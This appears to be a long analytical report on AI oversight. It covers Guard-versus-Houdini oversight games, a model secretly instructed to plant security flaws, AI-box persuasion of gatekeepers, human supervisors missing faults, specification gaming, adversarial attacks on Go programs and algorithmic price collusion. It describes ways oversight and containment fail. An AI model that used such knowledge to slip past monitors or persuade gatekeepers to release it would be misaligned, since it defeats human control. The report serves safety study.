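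If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, every overseer in the chain is at a disadvantage, because it faces a system above its own level. When the target starts 400 points ahead, the overseers in a two-step chain must both win from 200 points behind, which happens 6 per cent of the time. A chain therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading for systems of equal ability, and it cannot create that advantage.

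Even 58 per cent is far below the reliability people expect of dangerous technology. A Guard would need to be about 800 points ahead to win 99 per cent of the time in a single step. The risk also grows if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each round has a one in ten chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven rounds.

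#### What games and role-play cannot show

These percentages do not estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI. The Houdinis tried to defeat oversight because a prompt told them to. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, and a model that escapes in a story may be unable to carry out its plan in reality. The faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to human readers. Stronger Houdinis did better there mainly because they produced more working faults, and those faults were no more likely to get past the Guard than the working faults of weaker Houdinis.

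The games also leave out advantages that each side would have in practice. A company can test its own model thousands of times, inspect its internal workings, run copies of it and ask outside experts, whereas a Guard in Backdoor Code only reads a program. A real adversary could behave well for months while waiting for a good opportunity. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that the steps are independent, but an unnoticed flaw in one trusted system could affect its judgement of every system after it.

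The rating scale is also a problem. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like. Nobody knows how many points separate a person from a superintelligence, or whether straight lines fitted to models such as GPT-4o continue that far. The method carries over best, since a developer could measure both slopes for a realistic oversight task and find out whether each new generation of models makes oversight easier or harder.

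### Choosing an error rate in advance

Another approach accepts that weak overseers make mistakes and tries to fix how often the mistakes cause harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a strong agent propose several actions and add a safe default, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every option. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, the larger the penalty for that action. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

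U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own score, Δ is the total difference in the overseers' scores, and λ sets how cautious the system is.

People choose an acceptable rate of violations, α, and λ changes after every action. In the main experiment, a violation raised λ by 0.3 × (1 − α), and an action without one lowered it by 0.3 × α. With α at 5 per cent, a violation adds 0.285 and each clean action subtracts 0.015, so it takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation, which makes one violation in 20 actions, or 5 per cent. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate is at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

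They tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with varying effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The overseers' scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the minimal solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
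| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always take the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but with a 5 per cent target it solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight. The reviewers also contributed little. Someone who picked the most thorough solution at random one time in eleven, and the minimal one otherwise, would also accept flawed solutions 5 per cent of the time and would solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. The ten reviews improved on that by less than one percentage point. Overman and Bayati's method does have the advantage of adjusting as it goes, whereas the random method works only if people already know how often the thorough solutions are flawed. But that advantage comes more from the adjustment rule than from the overseers' ability to recognise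 danger.

Caution reduced the agent's reward less in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 15 per cent, the agent cut its rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and earned about as much reward as before.

The proof assumes that the default is safe and that someone finds out after each action whether it did harm. That feedback can be somewhat delayed or contain some random error. Like Ashby's thermostat, the method corrects itself only after an error, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to rare catastrophes.

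### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

The capability gap matters much less when checking an answer is far easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is roughly that if a transformation built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, polynomials can also undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking the counterexample takes little more than algebra. One calculates the factor to confirm that it is the same everywhere, then confirms that two different points land in the same place, so nothing can undo the transformation. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find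 it.

In terms of the counting game, the overseer has reached the top of the curve. Anyone who can do the algebra will reject every false counterexample, so a more intelligent system is no better at passing one off as true. The same holds for proofs in Lean, such as Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as long as people carefully read the statement being proved.

It is much less clear how many important tasks are so much easier to check than to solve. Elasky and colleagues found that their stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems but judged 76 to 91 per cent of solutions correctly. A judge that approved every solution would be right about as often as the solver, so the judge's real advantage is how far its accuracy exceeds the solver's success rate. This advantage was positive for every pair but modest compared with the Jacobian case. The study also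 used only problems that a program could mark.

Software can be partly checked. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right output for chosen inputs, but in Backdoor Code the program's original tests had missed every fault that counted. A proof that the whole program meets its specification would be stronger evidence, if someone could write the specification. A plan for a company or a treatment for a new disease has no such test.

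Dividing a hard question into parts that people can check may help. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 20 per cent and the checks fail independently, a false claim passes five of them at most about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a person who misunderstands the subject may get all five wrong for the same reason, and a false claim could then pass them all close to 20 per cent of the time.

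People could restrict the most capable systems to work that can be reliably checked, which would include much of mathematics and some engineering and programming. Restricting their tasks this way would be valuable, but customers and governments would still want help with other questions. For those, an overseer can also watch how a system reaches its answer, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting more difficult with the most advanced models.

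## Experiments with people as supervisors and gatekeepers

Most of the judges in those experiments were AI models, but people usually make the final decision about a real system. Some would act as gatekeepers, who decide whether to release a system from its restrictions and may fail because it persuades them. Many more already act as supervisors, who check a system's work before anyone relies on it. They may fail simply because the system is usually right and checking it gets dull.

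### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to use a role-playing game to test the claim that containment would hold because a gatekeeper could always say no. He played a superintelligent AI in a sealed computer, and his opponent played the gatekeeper. They talked over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers released him. He later played three more games for larger stakes and lost two of them.

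After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. Several protect the gatekeeper. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and can step out of character. Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole power over the release and may not consult friends. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one and it counts as real within the game.

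Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky reasoned that people who never learn which arguments worked cannot tell themselves that they would have resisted. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether a real AI could use the same arguments. One commenter in the forum thread *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* discusses an argument that a real AI probably could not use. The AI player might ask the gatekeeper to consider how news of a release would affect the public. A gatekeeper who wanted people to take the danger of AI seriously would have a good reason to lose the game, but no reason to release a real AI.

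The players are also few and self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Another person who played the AI reports in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* that the game was frustrating and that a lot of time went to details such as the design of imaginary nanobots. These people chose to play and to publish, so their accounts cannot show how often gatekeepers give in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they refute the claim that nobody could persuade a determined gatekeeper, since one counterexample is enough to do that.

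The rules also don't require several gatekeepers to agree, an obvious precaution that Yudkowsky suggested as a variant. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of persuading a given gatekeeper each day, it has a 63 per cent chance of persuading a lone gatekeeper at least once in 100 days. If it must persuade two on the same day, and their decisions are independent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. In practice, an argument that persuades one gatekeeper may well persuade a colleague with the same training.

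### Trials of persuasion

Controlled trials provide better numbers, although they mostly measure changes in political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved them, compared with an unrelated chat, and how many more points the AI models moved them.

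| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

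The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The models replied within a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

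These results suggest that limiting how fast and how much a system can write to its gatekeeper would be a simple containment precaution. Even with these limits, the system would still be as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

Other trials find that current models are persuasive in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

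In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

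Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. Four in ten users in that group never encountered the topic, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. When the assistant did bring it up, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances saw more than twice as many of its arguments but changed their minds no more than others did. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly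 less willing to keep using it.

### From political opinions to a trained gatekeeper

These users were protected because the system had few openings to persuade them. A gatekeeper whose job is to discuss with a system whether to trust it would not have that protection, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading does little to protect against a gatekeeper's mistake, because a gatekeeper who wavers for one minute may do something that nobody can undo.

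In other ways, the trials make persuasion look easier than it would be against a gatekeeper. When participants change an answer about a UK policy, it has no consequences for them and breaks no rule. They were not trained or told to resist persuasion, or warned that their partner might be an AI with something to gain. Changing a gatekeeper's beliefs also may not change what the gatekeeper does, just as a prison guard can come to believe that a prisoner is innocent and still not unlock the door.

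Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders. AI can therefore reverse many people's stated views, but neither team tested whether it can make people break a rule they are responsible for enforcing. The donation experiment comes closest because it measured an action, but the most anyone could lose was £1.

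### People who check a model's answers

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether people can get reliable answers from a model they cannot trust. The test used *sandwiching*, a design proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts, who can judge the results. Participants answered exam questions, many on specialised subjects, or had only five minutes per question to answer questions about 5,000-word stories. They could ask a chatbot whatever they liked.

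| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined votes of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it. But the figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task who had done better alone than the model did. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, help that real supervisors would often not have. Even when the combined vote on an exam question was as confident as possible, it was wrong 19 per cent of the time.

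Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people did worse on exam questions when they had longer conversations with the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The researchers suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, the early success depended on people knowing things that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

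Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects that few participants knew. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its first answer was correct for three of the four questions. Talking with the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its first answer.

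Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both options. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to each one and then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, or some 16 hours in total per person. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up when checking its answer. Those with the list answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, and those without it 74 per cent, so neither group did better than if it had simply accepted GPT-4's answers.

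Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People who found support for any claim in an answer may have taken it as support for the conclusion. The same pattern appeared in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

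### Automation bias and lapses of vigilance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a mistaken suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Professional expertise only partly protects against this bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

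*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people as they supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

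A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people will supervise a more reliable system less carefully, because they will see fewer reminders that it can fail. In earlier interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

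Better displays may not make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) includes a user study of a redesigned screen that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Whether a human in the loop improves decisions

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them. Such rules are based on the assumption that a person who reviews a system's decisions will improve them. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to improve results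 when the task was to create something. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the results worse.

Supervisors of a system that outperforms them are in the second, less favourable position. But a supervisor who makes routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they also prevent a rare disaster. An experiment that counts correct answers would barely measure that benefit.

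Reviewers can also pass on a system's faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions because they anchored on it. Someone who knew only that a human made each decision might have assumed the human had corrected the algorithm.

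Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make supervision even harder. Agents take more steps than anyone can read, and they request approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill they need to judge it, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Skill seems to matter, since among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent faults and beginners 17 per cent, though these groups had only seven and six people.

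Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and regular practice at the underlying work. They base these remedies on research into automation and human attention but do not test them on people who supervise AI agents.

### Conditions that help

More time helps if people use it to look for faults. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the difference must be repair time, but they also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also had plenty of time, but for much of it they grew more confident in wrong answers.

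Independent information may protect people from that mistake. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the people who had seen the answers. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while the worst two scored 58 and 50. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to have supervisors investigate a question before they see the system's answer, at least when the stakes justify the extra work.

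Narrow questions make a system's answers easier to test. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found it useful to ask a separate true-or-false question about each option, restarting the conversation each time so that the model had no access to its earlier answers. Contradictions between the answers then showed where the model was uncertain. For the story questions, participants asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

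In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the model's replies to different questions, or both. If a deceptive system kept its story consistent, people would find no contradictions, but any quotation it invented would still be missing from the text.

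None of these experiments varied whether supervisors had authority to refuse, so the case for giving it to them rests on reasoning. A supervisor who sees a fault but cannot stop the work does not control it. One who can refuse only by missing a deadline will probably refuse too rarely, just as people corrected fewer AI suggestions when corrections took more effort. Organisations can make refusing as easy as approving, and protect people who refuse from blame for the delay. For a decision as serious as releasing a contained system, they can also require every gatekeeper to agree, although one mistaken gatekeeper could then keep a safe and useful system contained.

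## Experiments and recorded cases with narrow systems

Supervisors check for the faults they can imagine, but systems built for a single job have often behaved in ways their makers had not imagined. Engineers have worked with such systems for decades and have recorded many cases. Some show how a bounded task can have unbounded consequences through the routes described above, such as unexpected means and interaction with other systems. In others, a strong system had an unnoticed weakness, people gave a system a new purpose, or a restriction on training did not have the effect its designers expected.

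### Unexpected means

Arbital imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio. A real computer-designed circuit once did something similar, though it only received signals. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary algorithm that built circuits from ten transistors. It tried random designs, then repeatedly recombined and altered those that scored best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the algorithm something to build on.

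Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board working as an aerial. These signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted.

Layzell had restricted the parts, but the circuits could still use any physical effect in the room. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Lampson had worried about information leaking out of a program through channels that nobody had listed, and here information leaked into the circuits through such channels. The circuits never left the laboratory, so no harm followed.

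*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated creatures.

| Task | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Repair a faulty program that sorts numbers | A program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order |
| Match the correct answers stored in some files | A program that deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect marks to it and its rivals |
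| Bring a landing aircraft to a smooth stop | Control software that applied a force too large for the simulator to store, which the simulator recorded as zero |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board against other students' programs | A player that chose squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed |

These systems, which were not intelligent, found the loopholes by trial and error, and the researchers usually closed them by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. The braking software could have killed a pilot, but it ran only in a simulation. Its designer became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions had appeared almost at once.

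The five-in-a-row player shows how easily a game can stop being closed. Like the tic-tac-toe table in the earlier example, it could only choose a square. But the board had no edge, so its choice also determined how much memory the opponents' programs needed, an effect not covered by the rules of the game.

Lehman and colleagues also describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop simple self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment before releasing it into the main one, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, like those in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some of them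 passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

The test deleted every fast copier it detected, and the ones it missed multiplied. This selected for programs that escaped detection, even though the programs had no awareness of being tested. Any developer who repeatedly discards systems that fail a fixed test, and builds new ones from those that pass, risks selecting for systems that hide the unwanted behavior from the test.

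#### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI called this behaviour harmless in a game.

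DeepMind (2020) explained the failure in terms of *shaping rewards*, which are small rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn. They can change which strategy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest potential-based scheme, designers give every position s a value Φ(s), and an agent that moves from s to s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is the distance a boat has covered along the course, in metres. Moving from 100 to 130 earns 30 points, and going back to 100 loses them, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, each circle earned the points for three targets, and the boat never lost them. Designers who knew the theory could have removed the incentive to circle without foreseeing that the boat would circle in the lagoon, but they would still have needed a correct reward for the race.

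An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is exactly what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of each level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because running there had earned the reward just as reliably in training as looking for the coin.

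#### Move 37

Narrow systems can also succeed by unexpected means. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played the program's 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo's engineers estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee had thought of the program as a probability calculator, but said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

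AlphaGo could only place stones, and its makers wanted it to win, so its surprising moves did no harm. The boat that circled instead of finishing the race was just as surprising, but its score did not reward finishing, which was the point of the race.

### Superhuman players with hidden weaknesses

Lee won the fourth game after an unusual move of his own, move 78. AlphaGo answered it badly, and according to Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, the program's output did not reflect the mistake until about eight moves later. Later programs were much stronger than AlphaGo was in that match, but they had a weakness that people could learn to exploit in most games.

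In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The researchers could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they had no direct access to its internal settings. They used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training.

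The attacker gets the Go program KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

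The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. Ratings such as the Elo scores that Engels and colleagues used for overseers place every player on a single scale. The attacker would rate far below the amateurs and KataGo far above them, so the formula would give the attacker almost no chance against KataGo. A capability gap measured on ordinary opponents can therefore poorly predict results against an opponent trained to find weaknesses.

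People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without further help from a computer. He also beat a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

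KataGo is still very hard to beat with ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat it 2–1 (凤凰网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Observers had thought even one win would be a good result for him. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) presented his comeback after losing the first game as a sign of hope for human intelligence.

#### Attempts at repair

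From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and other repairs, each time against freshly trained attackers.

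| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on examples of the ring trick | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with over twice as much of this training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with examples of the two December attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version after nine rounds of attack and defence | New form of ring | 512 | 81% |

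In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The table's rows use different amounts of search, so they do not show whether KataGo was getting safer, but every version searched enough to be superhuman. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that program too.

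A KataGo developer explained the difficulty in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, the shapes inside them, how the stones connect and much else, so there are a huge number of possible situations. They rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about one kind of ring does not carry over well to others. People, by contrast, can learn the idea from a few examples. The gift attack works for a similar reason. The rule against repetition so rarely changes which move is right that the network seems to have learned to ignore it.

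The weakness may have survived since then. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former champion Ke Jie says that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they were stupid. This is weak evidence because it is a live-stream remark reported in a user-uploaded article. KataGo released much stronger networks in March and April 2026, according to its update log, so win rates measured on the 2023 and 2024 versions may not apply to them.

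Pelrine's victories count against the view that people must lose any contest with a more capable system. But he learned from an attacker trained against a copy of KataGo, and losing a game did no harm. People trying to stop a superintelligence might have no copy to practise on and only one attempt. An AI system that people rely on to oversee other systems could have the same kind of weakness. It might judge ordinary cases better than any person and still approve something a beginner would reject, if the system it was checking had found a pattern that exploited the weakness.

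Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit, which makes their success more troubling for other systems.

### Harm from programs that react to each other

#### Pricing programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which learning programs set prices for simulated rival firms. The main experiment had two firms, and each program could choose from only 15 prices. Each program received the prices from the previous round, kept a running estimate of how profitable each choice would be, and sometimes tried a price at random. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices.

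To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit π with two benchmarks, the profit under ordinary competition (π_C) and the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly (π_M):

profit gain = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C).

A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means a perfect cartel. With a production cost of 1 per item, competing firms would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each, while firms pricing together as a monopoly would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. The programs typically reached gains of 0.7 to 0.9, earning most of the extra profit a cartel could have made.

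The high prices might have meant only that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price once. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices gradually returned to their old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter their members from lowering prices.

The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 20 months at one a minute. The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing*, found that programs that also calculated what they would have earned at other prices could end up much closer to competitive pricing.

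*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted the software increased their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the rise began about a year later. This pattern fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. But the researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

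Software can also raise prices without anything like a cartel. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online sellers of allergy medicines, some of which could change prices much more often than others. A slower seller gains little by undercutting a rival whose program will match the cut within the hour, so it keeps its price higher. Drivers and patients pay more under either explanation, even though each program does only what its owner wants.

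#### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day.

The two US market regulators published a joint account that September. It centres on a program that an investment company used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which tracked the value of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only instruction was to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

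High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program set its sales at 9 per cent of trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because traders are passing the same contracts around, such a rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

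An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Individual shares had no matching safeguard at the time, and a few traded for as little as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, but some investors who had sold during the fall still lost money. Rules set in advance can therefore act as fast as the programs, but they must cover everywhere the trouble can spread.

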